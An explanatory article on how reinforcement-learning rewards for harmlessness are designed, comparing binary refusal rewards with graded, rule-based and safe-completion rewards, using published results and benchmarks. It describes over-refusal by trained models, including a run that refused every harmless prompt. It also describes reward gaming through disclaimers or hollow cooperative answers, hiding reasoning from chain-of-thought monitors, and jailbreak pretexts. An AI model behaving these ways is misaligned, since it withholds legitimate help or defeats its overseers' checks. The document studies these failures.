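# Graded safety rewards and binary refusal rewards in reinforcement learning for harmlessness

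## What is a model rewarded for when it is trained to be harmless?

Reinforcement learning for harmlessness happens late in a language model's training. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and has usually had some practice at answering requests, but it will often answer a harmful request as readily as an innocent one. Developers therefore have the model answer many prompts, score each answer, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The model learns about harm at this stage only through this score, called the reward, so what it learns depends heavily on what the score measures.

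A binary refusal reward gives full credit for refusing a prompt marked unsafe or complying with one marked safe, and no credit otherwise. A graded reward can also give partial credit. In August 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explained how OpenAI had trained GPT-5. The company had moved away from rewarding correct refusals and towards rewarding "safe completions", answers that help as far as its content policy (the written rules on what output it allows) permits.

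### One turn of the training loop

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives all the numbers for a small training run. The run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used 12,000 prompts, of which 40 percent were harmful requests, 30 percent were borderline requests and 30 percent were ordinary instructions. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts drawn from this set.

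A grader model called Jev then scored all 256 answers. Jev is a commercial system that returns the probability of "yes" to a fixed question. For harmful prompts, the question was whether the answer meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. For the other prompts, it was whether the answer declines or deflects the request. In the basic version, the reward was one minus the probability of "yes". The program then adjusted a small set of added parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable and answers with low rewards less probable, and the next step began with the adjusted model. Over 300 steps the model wrote 76,800 answers, and no human supplied a reward for any of them.

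To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI, people compared the model's outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how those preferences became the reward for fine-tuning GPT-3. The standard way to do this is to train a separate reward model on the comparisons and use it to score new answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) points out that human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect and go out of date when the safety guidelines change. Much recent safety training replaces new human labels with classifiers or language models prompted with written rules.

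The last part of the loop, the update, depends on whether a reward of 0.7 is good or poor for a given prompt. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the second model and uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. Each answer is judged only against the others in its group, so people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Eight seems to be common in safety work. The run above used eight, as did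 Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, and Kim and Kumar (2026), *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*.

### Learning from one's own answers

Researchers call this kind of loop on-policy because the model learns from answers it has just written. In supervised fine-tuning, the other common method, a person or another model writes the answers in advance, and training makes them more probable. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separates two differences between the methods. One is who writes the answers the model trains on. The other is that reinforcement learning makes poor answers less probable, while supervised fine-tuning doesn't train on them.

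Most developers use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They then used 2,000 prompts without answers for reinforcement learning. The supervised stage matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows now and then. If a model answers every awkward question with the same one-line refusal, the grader has nothing else to reward.

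Training on the model's own answers also seems to do less damage to its existing abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and found that reinforcement learning left older skills nearly intact while supervised fine-tuning eroded them. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters, and included two safety datasets among the skills a model might lose. Both teams attribute the effect to on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from bad answers protects older skills, and their results went against that explanation. All of these results come from tasks with a checkable right answer and a reward of 0 or 1. They give reason to expect that safety training by reinforcement learning will do less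 damage to a model's other abilities, but they don't test safety training itself.

### Kinds of request, and two ways to fail

Yuan and colleagues use a rubric that sorts requests by the intent evident in the prompt. A benign request is clearly not harmful, a malicious one states or strongly implies harmful intent, and a dual-use one leaves the intent unclear, so the same answer could help with a harmless or a harmful goal. One of their dual-use examples is a request for ways to regain access to an account, which could come from someone locked out of their own email or someone who wants to read another person's. The request would be benign if it asked how to reset one's own password, and malicious if it asked how to get into an ex-partner's account unnoticed.

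*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set from such triplets, keeping the task fixed and changing only the intent. The dual-use prompts caused the most trouble, because the model writing them kept making the intent plainly innocent or plainly malicious, and those prompts had to be rewritten. Yuan and colleagues report a similar difficulty with their classifier, which they say leans towards labelling arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

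A model trained to be harmless can still comply with harmful requests, and it can also over-refuse, which means refusing requests that are in fact harmless. For example, a model over-refuses if it won't tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) quotes this example and defines over-refusal a little more widely, as withholding a helpful response when a safe and plausible one was possible. Under this definition, flatly refusing a dual-use question can also count if a useful partial answer existed.

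Residual harm, the harmful output that remains after safety training, has a frequency and a severity, which can change independently. If a trained model still writes an insulting message about a classmate in one attempt out of fifty, the frequency is 2 percent whether the message is a feeble joke or a threat. To capture this difference, Yuan and colleagues also rate unsafe answers on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combines how bad the content is with how likely it is to lead to real harm.

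### What the benchmarks count

XSTest is a test set often used to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted each answer by hand into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and counted an answer that only offered an alternative as a full refusal. The original Llama 2 chat model, with its default system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent and partly refused 2 percent.

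Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench, a much larger benchmark than XSTest, which they considered too easy by 2024. They had one language model rewrite toxic prompts into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a "hard" subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time refused. They also included 600 toxic prompts as a check. Some toxic prompts will have slipped into the safe set, under 2 percent by their own estimate. The benchmark counts refusals, and across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

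HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), measures the opposite failure, in which a model does something harmful. It lists 510 harmful behaviours, and a classifier decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that do. In one of the runs by Lee and colleagues, which also rewarded helpfulness on the non-harmful prompts, that rate fell from 28.7 percent before training to 3.3 percent or less after it. The rate depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to elicit the behaviour. Kim and colleagues average over four methods of attack, so HarmBench results from two papers may not be comparable.

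StrongREJECT is a benchmark of 313 forbidden prompts that scores each answer from 0 to 1. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because earlier tests counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense. Their grader gives 0 for a refusal and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score therefore measures how useful an answer is to the person asking, and a complete answer to a minor request scores as high as a complete answer to a serious one. Some later work, such as *ThinkSafe* (2026), reports StrongREJECT results only as the share of harmful answers.

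A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench and StrongREJECT and the worst possible score on XSTest and OR-Bench, so careful researchers report at least one benchmark from each pair. None of the four was designed to measure whether a model gives a good partial answer to a dual-use question.

### Judging the prompt or judging the output

Rewards for harmlessness differ in two ways that writers often confuse. First, a reward can be based on a judgement of the prompt (should the model refuse it?) or of the output (is it harmful?). Second, the score can be binary or take intermediate values.

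The shopkeeper's question illustrates the first difference. If the reward depends on how the prompt is labeled and the label is "safe", the model earns the reward for any answer that complies, even one that goes on to explain how to defeat a security tag. If the label is "unsafe", the model earns the reward by refusing the shopkeeper. If the reward depends on the output instead, the label doesn't matter, and a list of common tricks with advice on spotting them would pass.

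All four combinations exist.

| | Yes-or-no score | Score with intermediate values |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges the prompt** | Refusal training as Yuan and colleagues describe it: credit for refusing unsafe prompts and complying with safe ones | Rule-based rewards by Mu and colleagues: the prompt's category fixes whether to refuse, and the answer earns more the better it fits the rules for that response |
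| **Judges the output** | A variant tested by Lee and colleagues: 1 if the grader puts the probability of harm below one half, otherwise 0 | The basic reward of Lee and colleagues, one minus the probability of harm; also safe completions, which multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score |

OpenAI's switch to safe completions moved from the top left of this table to the bottom right, changing both what the reward judges and how finely it scores. If the new models behave better, comparing them with the old ones doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging the output and how much from using a finer score. The two rewards from Lee and colleagues in the bottom row share a grader and differ only in the score, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the effect of a finer score.

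The rows overlap in practice. Lee and colleagues judge the output, but the prompt's label determines which question the grader answers about it. Kim and colleagues similarly score responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless prompts for helpfulness. The helpfulness score is useful because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is harmless text, so a reward based only on harm in the output gives it the highest score and does nothing to discourage needless refusals.

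### Four meanings of "graded"

A score with intermediate values may be tracking any of four things, and papers do not always say which.

- **Severity of harm.** The safety score in OpenAI's safe-completion reward is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline or minor one.
- **Helpfulness.** The grader scores how much use the answer is to the person who asked. The safe-completion reward has such a score, and Kim and colleagues take theirs from a general-purpose reward model.
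- **Rules met.** Mu and colleagues break the desired behaviour into small statements that a grader can check one at a time, for example that a refusal contains a short apology or that it does not scold the user. More of the right statements, more reward.
- **A grader's probability.** This is the reward in the run by Lee and colleagues. The grader answers a yes-or-no question, and the training program uses its degree of confidence as the score.

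Rewards based on severity and rewards based on the probability of harm are easy to confuse, because both range from 0 to 1 and both fall as an answer gets worse. But a harm probability of 0.5 means the grader rates the answer as equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the possible harm may be trivial or serious. Under a probability reward, a mildly harmful answer with a harm probability near 1 gets almost no reward, while a dangerous answer with a harm probability of 0.5 gets half the maximum. A severity reward would be higher for the mildly harmful answer.

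Developers also combine the four. Mu and colleagues use the grader's probability that each statement is true as an input to their reward, so the reward reflects both the rules met and the grader's confidence. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes separate continuous scores for safety, utility and honesty, which are combined differently depending on the type of prompt. Safety takes priority for harmful prompts, while the formula for benign prompts includes a minimum so that a high safety score cannot make up for a useless answer.

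## What does a reward for refusing or complying teach?

Under a binary refusal reward, developers decide whether the model should refuse or comply before it responds. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI assigns every safety-related prompt to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and has a written specification for each category of what the model may output. Before GPT-5, the rules on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse outright if the prompt asked for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to asking, and to answer in full otherwise. The grader only had to check whether the model had refused or answered.

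Suppose the developers have marked a prompt "refuse" and the model writes eight answers to it. Two are refusals, five comply in full, and one is a cautious overview that leaves out anything dangerous. The refusals score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO makes the refusals more likely because they scored above the average, and the other six less likely because they scored below it. It penalizes the cautious overview as much as each of the five full answers. If all eight had complied, every answer would have scored 0, the same as the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

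The reward is just as coarse for a prompt marked "comply". A full answer earns 1 whatever it contains, as with the shopkeeper's question. Yuan and colleagues make this criticism of refusal training, which they say concentrates on when to refuse and neglects what an unsafe output is.

### Where the best choice flips

Each training prompt has one label, but the model gets only the wording, and prompts with similar wording can have different labels. Let *p* be the share of "refuse" labels among the training prompts that the model can't tell apart from the one it is answering. The reward is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, so refusing earns *p* on average and complying earns 1 − *p*.

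The reward for a partial answer depends on how the grader classifies it. If the grader counts it as a refusal a fraction *q* of the time and as compliance otherwise, it earns *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) on average. This is a weighted average of the rewards for refusing and complying, so it can equal but never exceed the larger of the two. If the grader rewards only clear refusals and full compliance, a partial answer earns nothing. The table shows the average rewards when *q* is one half.

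| Share of "refuse" labels (*p*) | Refuse | Comply | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Between the second and third rows, the best choice switches from answering everything to answering nothing. Changing a few words in a prompt could move it from one row to the other. The partial answer earns close to the highest reward in both rows but never the highest, so a model that learns to maximise this reward has no incentive to give one.

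A real model won't switch at exactly one half. Training usually ends well before the model earns the highest possible reward, and refusing and complying earn almost the same reward near one half. The reward therefore gives the weakest guidance on the prompts where the decision is hardest, and the model's behaviour there may depend on the habits it had before this training.

This calculation does not include how bad the harm would be, so the best choice switches from complying to refusing at the same value of *p* for a prompt about a prank as for one about a pathogen. Developers can move that point by penalizing one mistake more heavily. Suppose that complying with a prompt marked "refuse" loses *c* points instead of earning 0. Complying then earns (1 − *p*) − *cp* on average, refusing still earns *p*, and the two are equal when *p* = 1/(2 + *c*). With *c* = 3, the switch happens at 0.2, so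 the model earns more by refusing even some kinds of request that are harmless almost four times out of five. The penalty improves safety but causes needless refusals, and the model still has no reason to give a partial answer. Yuan and colleagues describe the same dilemma for the people who write the rules, who can forbid all virology questions or accept that some dangerous answers will get through.

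The flip also favours people who are prepared to rephrase. Someone with an honest question will often accept a refusal, while someone set on getting the information can try a different pretext. If each new wording has a one in ten chance of getting the model to comply, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often present a malicious request as security research or coursework, then steer the conversation from general discussion to working specifics. A model that has learned only to judge the request has little else to stop it from giving a harmful answer once the pretext has worked.

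### Two prompts for the same information

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts about pyrotechnics that ask for the same technical figures, and the answers that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave to them. One prompt reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with working figures. The other opens with a blunt "tell me how", and Yuan and colleagues call it slightly more explicitly malicious. o3 replied only, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

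OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning that o3 wrote before each answer. In the extract for the exercise, o3 treats the request as a design calculation and doesn't mention the safety rules. In the extract for the blunt version, o3 classes the request as one for dangerous instructions, decides that the rules on weapons probably forbid answering, and concludes that it must refuse. In both extracts, o3 doesn't consider giving only part of the answer.

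At least one of o3's two answers was wrong. If the figures are safe to share, it over-refused the blunt prompt, and if they are dangerous, it should not have given them out when the question was phrased as an exercise.

Tone alone hardly seems to justify o3 giving a complete answer to one prompt and none to the other. Wording may be evidence of intent, since people who mean harm may phrase things differently from students, and a human expert would take that into account. Under OpenAI's newer policy, a model should still refuse someone who states a clear intent to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. But the blunt prompt states no such intent, and its tone is weak evidence of one.

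GPT-5's answer to the exercise-style prompt withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Yuan and colleagues don't show its answer to the blunt version, so we can't tell from this example whether GPT-5 treats the two alike. They chose the pair to illustrate their argument and show only one o3 answer to each prompt. The example is good evidence that a refusal-trained model can flip in this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

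### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment. Melody Guan and colleagues introduced the method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024), with results for o1, an earlier reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Guan and colleagues blamed many safety failures on two features of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, even in difficult cases, and they never saw the safety rules. They had to infer the rules from examples that developers had labeled using them.

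Deliberative alignment puts the text of the safety specification into the training data. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives this model prompts sorted by safety category, along with the specification for each category, and collects its chains of thought and answers. A second model, which also has the specification, filters out the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on the remaining examples. Because the chains of thought refer to a specification that is no longer in the prompt, the model learns to recall it. The second model then grades the first model's answers during reinforcement learning, and no human writes or labels answers at any stage.

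In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks o1, in a letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them, and tells it not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the request, recognises the cipher as an attempt to get around the rules, goes through the rule on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses in one sentence. Its reasoning includes the point that running such a site might not be illegal. o1 could conceivably have given a partial answer about ordinary, lawful payment services, but it treated the request as something to accept or reject as a whole.

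It is not entirely clear what the grader scored during reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes a reward model "with access to our safety policies". The paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, similarly describes a judge model that receives the safety specifications. Neither description gives the scale of the score. Going by these descriptions, the grader checked whether an answer followed the rules for its category, which is a broader question than whether the model refused. OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that the method let it draw the boundary between "compliance, refusal, and safe completion" more finely than before, so the rules already allowed for a third kind of answer.

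Eight months later, Yuan and colleagues described the same method more narrowly. The reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, and the instructions for the supervised stage told the model to choose between complying and refusing. The two descriptions agree wherever the rules demand a refusal, because an answer then follows the rules only if it refuses. For illicit behaviour, where most dual-use requests fall, the older rules were close to yes-or-no anyway. It seems fair to call o3's training binary for those requests, though the grader may have used intermediate scores and some categories may have allowed more than two responses. If so, much of the sharp boundary came from the rules, and a finer score would not have removed it.

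Accounts also differ on whether the grader saw the chain of thought. *LLMs之o3* says the grader scored both the reasoning and the answer. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, the grader saw the reasoning when filtering examples for the supervised stage but only the prompt and final answer during reinforcement learning. BlueDot's version is more plausible because OpenAI wanted to monitor chains of thought for signs of deception, and a model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to leave out the incriminating parts without behaving any better.

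OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more of the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest. This is a strong result for a method that Yuan and colleagues class as refusal training, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the reward. o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including that it reasoned before answering. In OpenAI's ablations, which remove parts of the training to see what each contributes, the supervised stage gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refined it. Both benchmarks consist mostly of clear cases, so a model can do very well on them and still switch between full compliance and outright refusal on borderline requests.

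*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which builds on deliberative alignment, reports that explicit lists of safety rules push models to match each request against the list. This makes them less responsive to harmless prompts and leaves them exposed to hazards that the list omits. It proposes training on worked cases as well as rules, because cases better convey how a decision depends on its context. Since this weakness comes from what the model reasons about, changing the reward alone might not fix it.

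### The case for hard refusals

Despite these faults, a binary refusal reward is easy to specify and check. People can review the labels before training starts, argue about the doubtful ones and correct them. The grader then only has to recognise a refusal, and hard refusals nearly all look alike. Judging the content of an answer takes much more knowledge. To decide whether a laboratory procedure would help someone make a weapon, a grader has to know whether the procedure works and which steps are hard to find elsewhere. Guan and colleagues point out that as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their outputs. Recognising a refusal doesn't get harder in the same way.

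The binary reward also gives the model fewer ways to mislead the grader. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the score, including behavior the grader rewards by mistake. If the grader judges how harmful an answer is, the model might learn to add disclaimers or an educational framing that makes a dangerous answer look acceptable. Framing doesn't help when the developers labeled the prompt "refuse" before the model answered. BlueDot worries that when one model grades another, an early mistake can grow in later stages without a person noticing. Judging only whether the model refused or complied gives the grader fewer chances to make that mistake.

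This protection works only for correctly labeled prompts. If the developers mark a dangerous prompt "comply", the reward will train the model to answer it, and the grader won't correct the error. The model can also game prompts marked "comply" to some extent by giving answers that look cooperative but contain little of use. If the training set has too few of these prompts, the model can earn nearly full reward by refusing everything.

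Giving a safe partial answer also requires the model to tell general information from practical help with wrongdoing, and a weak model may get this wrong. Yuan and colleagues consider the older yes-or-no rules appropriate for early models that didn't reason before answering, such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023. They think safe completions work especially well with stronger models. A developer training a small model today might reasonably choose hard refusals for the most dangerous subjects, since a one-line refusal can't reveal a detail that the model failed to recognise as dangerous.

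The case for binary refusal rewards is strongest for plainly malicious requests. There *p* is close to 1, so small changes of wording don't flip the decision, and withholding a partial answer does less harm because few of the people asking have a legitimate use for one. Yuan and colleagues accept that refusal training works against overtly malicious prompts. In their controlled comparison, the refusal-trained model was slightly safer than the one trained on safe completions when the request was malicious and concerned illicit wrongdoing, though they think the extra failures of the safe-completion model were probably less serious.

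## How do rule-based rewards score a response?

A grader that checks only whether the model refused gives the same credit to "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and to three paragraphs of moralizing that end in a refusal. OpenAI already tried to distinguish the two when training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), training on human preferences had left an early version brittle on some sensitive prompts and too cautious on innocent ones, so the company added another reward. A GPT-4 classifier used a written multiple-choice rubric to classify each answer, with options such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that didn't refuse. The model received this reward for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

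Rule Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues published in 2024, replace the multiple-choice question with about twenty yes-or-no checks, each with its own weight. The resulting score is graded, but the prompt's category still determines whether the model should refuse. OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the GPT-4 launch, including for GPT-4o mini, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

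### From a category to a list of checks

Mu and colleagues start from two written documents. One sorts requests into categories within the areas of erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other assigns each category a response type. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who write about harming themselves, acknowledges how the person feels but declines to describe methods. "Comply" means answering as helpfully as possible, and covers borderline requests such as classifying a hateful passage or summarising a news article about a crime. Both documents are simplified examples for the experiments, not OpenAI's production rules.

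The researchers then broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. They had noticed that language models are more accurate at judging a narrow point, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than at rating an answer against a long policy. The same proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the response type.

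| Proposition about the answer | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the model can't help | Required | Desired | Weight left to the fitting |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | Weight left to the fitting |
| Adds anything beyond a brief refusal | Must be false | Not used | Not used |
| Answers the request completely | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
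| Contains disallowed content | Worst class | Worst class | Worst class |

Under these rules, a hard refusal is flawed if it also points the user to something useful. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics prompt would have lost reward for offering suggestions if the prompt fell in a hard-refusal category.

Soft refusals must not list specific resources such as web links, a rule that may stem from an earlier problem with human labels. Some annotators ranking answers about self-harm had favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of annotators relying on their own assumptions when the instructions are incomplete.

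### From checks to a single score

For each proposition, a grader model reads the prompt, the answer and an instruction with a few examples, and replies "yes" or "no". The training program uses the grader's probabilities for the two words, so a "yes" with a low probability counts for less than one with a high probability. Mu and colleagues chose a grader trained only to be helpful, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

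The program also calculates five summary probabilities: that the answer is ideal, that it is acceptable but has style faults, that it is unacceptable, that it doesn't follow from the conversation, and that it contains disallowed content. It multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions to get each one, then scales the five to add up to one. With these included, the reward has 20 inputs for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for "comply" prompts.

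The total reward is a plain sum:

*R* = *H* + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

Here *H* is the score from a reward model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests. Each *φ* is one of the inputs, and the matching *w* is its weight.

The weights come from made-to-order comparisons. For every safety prompt, a model writes four answers of deliberately different quality. If the prompt calls for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with random faults such as scolding, and an answer with the harmful content. The rules put the four in order, and a fitting program looks for weights that make the total reward agree with that order. For each pair in which one answer should beat the other, it calculates a hinge loss:

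loss = max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better))

The fitting procedure minimises the average loss over all pairs of answers. A pair's loss is zero once the better answer leads by a full point, so a pair that the reward already separates well no longer affects the weights. OpenAI wants the rules to be just strong enough to enforce the safety preferences, so that the helpfulness model can still guide things like writing style. Because there are so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

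### A worked ranking

The example below uses three propositions and a prompt that calls for a hard refusal. All the weights, probabilities and helpfulness scores are invented. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for scolding the user and −3 for including disallowed content.

| Answer | Helpfulness score *H* | Refuses | Scolds | Disallowed content | Total *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.10 |
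| Scolding refusal | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Cautious overview | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.22 |
| Full harmful answer | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.90 |

The plain refusal scores 0.2 + 2 × 0.98 − 1.5 × 0.02 − 3 × 0.01 = 2.10. On helpfulness alone, the harmful answer would rank first and the plain refusal last, but the rules reverse this. The plain refusal scores 1.18 higher than the scolding one, so that pair adds nothing to the loss. If the weight on scolding were −1, the gap would shrink to 0.74, the pair would add 0.26 to the loss, and the fitting program would lower the weight again.

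With these numbers, the eight answers from the earlier example (two plain refusals, five full answers and one cautious overview) have an average reward of about 0.12. The overview's reward is well above that, so training would make it more likely, whereas the binary reward penalised it. The effect would be similar under PPO, which Mu and colleagues used. But once most of the model's answers are plain refusals, the average approaches 2.10, and training would make the overview less likely again.

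In the example set that Mu and colleagues describe for hard-refusal prompts, the only answer that complies at all is the harmful one. A fit to such sets can't separate helping from harming very well, and would probably put a negative weight on compliance itself. The rules also include no protection for a safe partial answer like the overview, so in practice its score and rank would depend on how the other weights happen to come out.

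The category boundary remains as sharp as before, because each response type has its own checklist. Mu and colleagues used automatic labels to assign the types during training. Human labellers agreed with 96 percent of the soft-refusal labels, 90 percent of the hard-refusal labels and 85 percent of the "comply" labels. If a prompt has the wrong label, the response is scored against the wrong checklist, and more careful scoring can't correct that error.

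### Results against human safety data

The training set had about 6,700 safety-related conversations, and the researchers set aside 880 of them for testing. People labelled only 518 answers for the method, and the researchers used these to tune the grader's instructions. The largest models were comparable in size to GPT-4, though OpenAI trained them on a much smaller mix of data.

Mu and colleagues compared three models, all trained with PPO. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human safety labels, for which experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7, producing more than 20,000 ratings. The third used the rule-based reward in place of those labels.

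Members of the research team then judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They considered 283 of the prompts harmless and thought the other 70 deserved a hard refusal. The harmless prompts included 198 from XSTest, and the rest of the set came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the table below, F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

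| Model | Answers without disallowed content (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 ± 1.3 | 98.1 ± 0.8 | 95.8 ± 0.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 91.7 ± 1.3 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3 ± 0.9 | 97.0 ± 1.0 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |

The rule-based model has the best F1 score, but it leads the helpfulness-only model by only 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 on the difference. This is weak evidence that the rules improved the overall balance. The lead over the human-data model is 5.4 points, several times its standard error.

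The F1 score also makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it was. The safety column counts all answers, including those to harmless prompts, so a model that fully answered all 70 harmful requests would still score about 80 percent. The helpfulness-only model gave disallowed content in 6.4 percent of its answers, or about 22, and if all of these were replies to harmful prompts, it failed on nearly a third of them. An automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat had a similar result. The helpfulness-only model avoided disallowed content in 69.3 percent of its answers, the rule-based model in 96.0 percent and the human-data model in 99.8 percent. Two other safety classifiers ranked the models in the same order.

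The human-data model was the safest by all of these measures. In the human evaluation it produced no disallowed content, while the rule-based model produced some in about ten answers, perhaps one in seven of the harmful prompts. F1 weights harmful answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer worried mainly about serious misuse could reasonably prefer the human-data model, even though it refused 15 percent of harmless prompts.

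Most of those needless refusals seem to have come from real conversations. In a separate automated test, the human-data model refused only about 9 of the 198 XSTest prompts (4.5 percent). If its refusal rate on XSTest was similar in the human evaluation, it must have refused more than 30 of the other 85 harmless prompts. A moderation model had classified those 85 as unsafe but the human judges had not, so they were probably more ambiguous than XSTest's questions.

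Neither kind of safety training measurably reduced general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the helpfulness-only model scored 75.9 percent, the human-data model 75.6 and the rule-based model 74.4, with standard errors of just under one point. The three also scored similarly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (38.5, 39.8 and 38.8), and on two tests of language understanding. A loss of about a point would have been too small to detect.

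### The run that refused everything

The human-data model in these results was the second attempt. The first attempt refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set and therefore received a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Annotators were instructed to collect varied answers but not told how many harmless prompts should include a refusal among the bad answers, and only a third did. All the data together therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. During PPO, the model could then get nearly full reward by refusing everything. The safety data caused this failure even though it made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data.

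To fix this, the researchers added a refusal, drawn from about 50 they had written by hand, to the comparisons for every harmless prompt. The retrained model became the baseline in the table. The rule-based reward avoids this failure because the checklist penalises any refusal of a "comply" prompt, so no reward model has to learn from examples that such refusals are bad.

The episode is a good argument for stating rules directly, but it also weakens the comparison with human data. The researchers fixed one imbalance in the human labels, but others may have remained, since the baseline still refused far more than the helpfulness-only model. Better-balanced human labels might have closed part of the gap.

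The human labels were also much more expensive. In a rough test of cost, the team cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number people labelled for the rule-based method. A smaller model trained on this reduced set refused 28.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 6.3 percent for a model of the same size trained with the rule-based reward.

### Which parts of the method matter

Mu and colleagues tested variations on a smaller model, which used about 0.5 percent of the computing power of the largest. The figures below come from automated grading of responses to their internal test prompts, with standard errors of up to about two points. Two column headings appear to be swapped in these rows of the appendix, so the order here follows the main text.

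| Training method | Answers without disallowed content (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 84.9 | 95.6 |
| Human safety data | 99.3 | 75.3 |
| Full rule-based method | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| Supervised safety examples, no rule-based reward | 89.2 | 95.6 |
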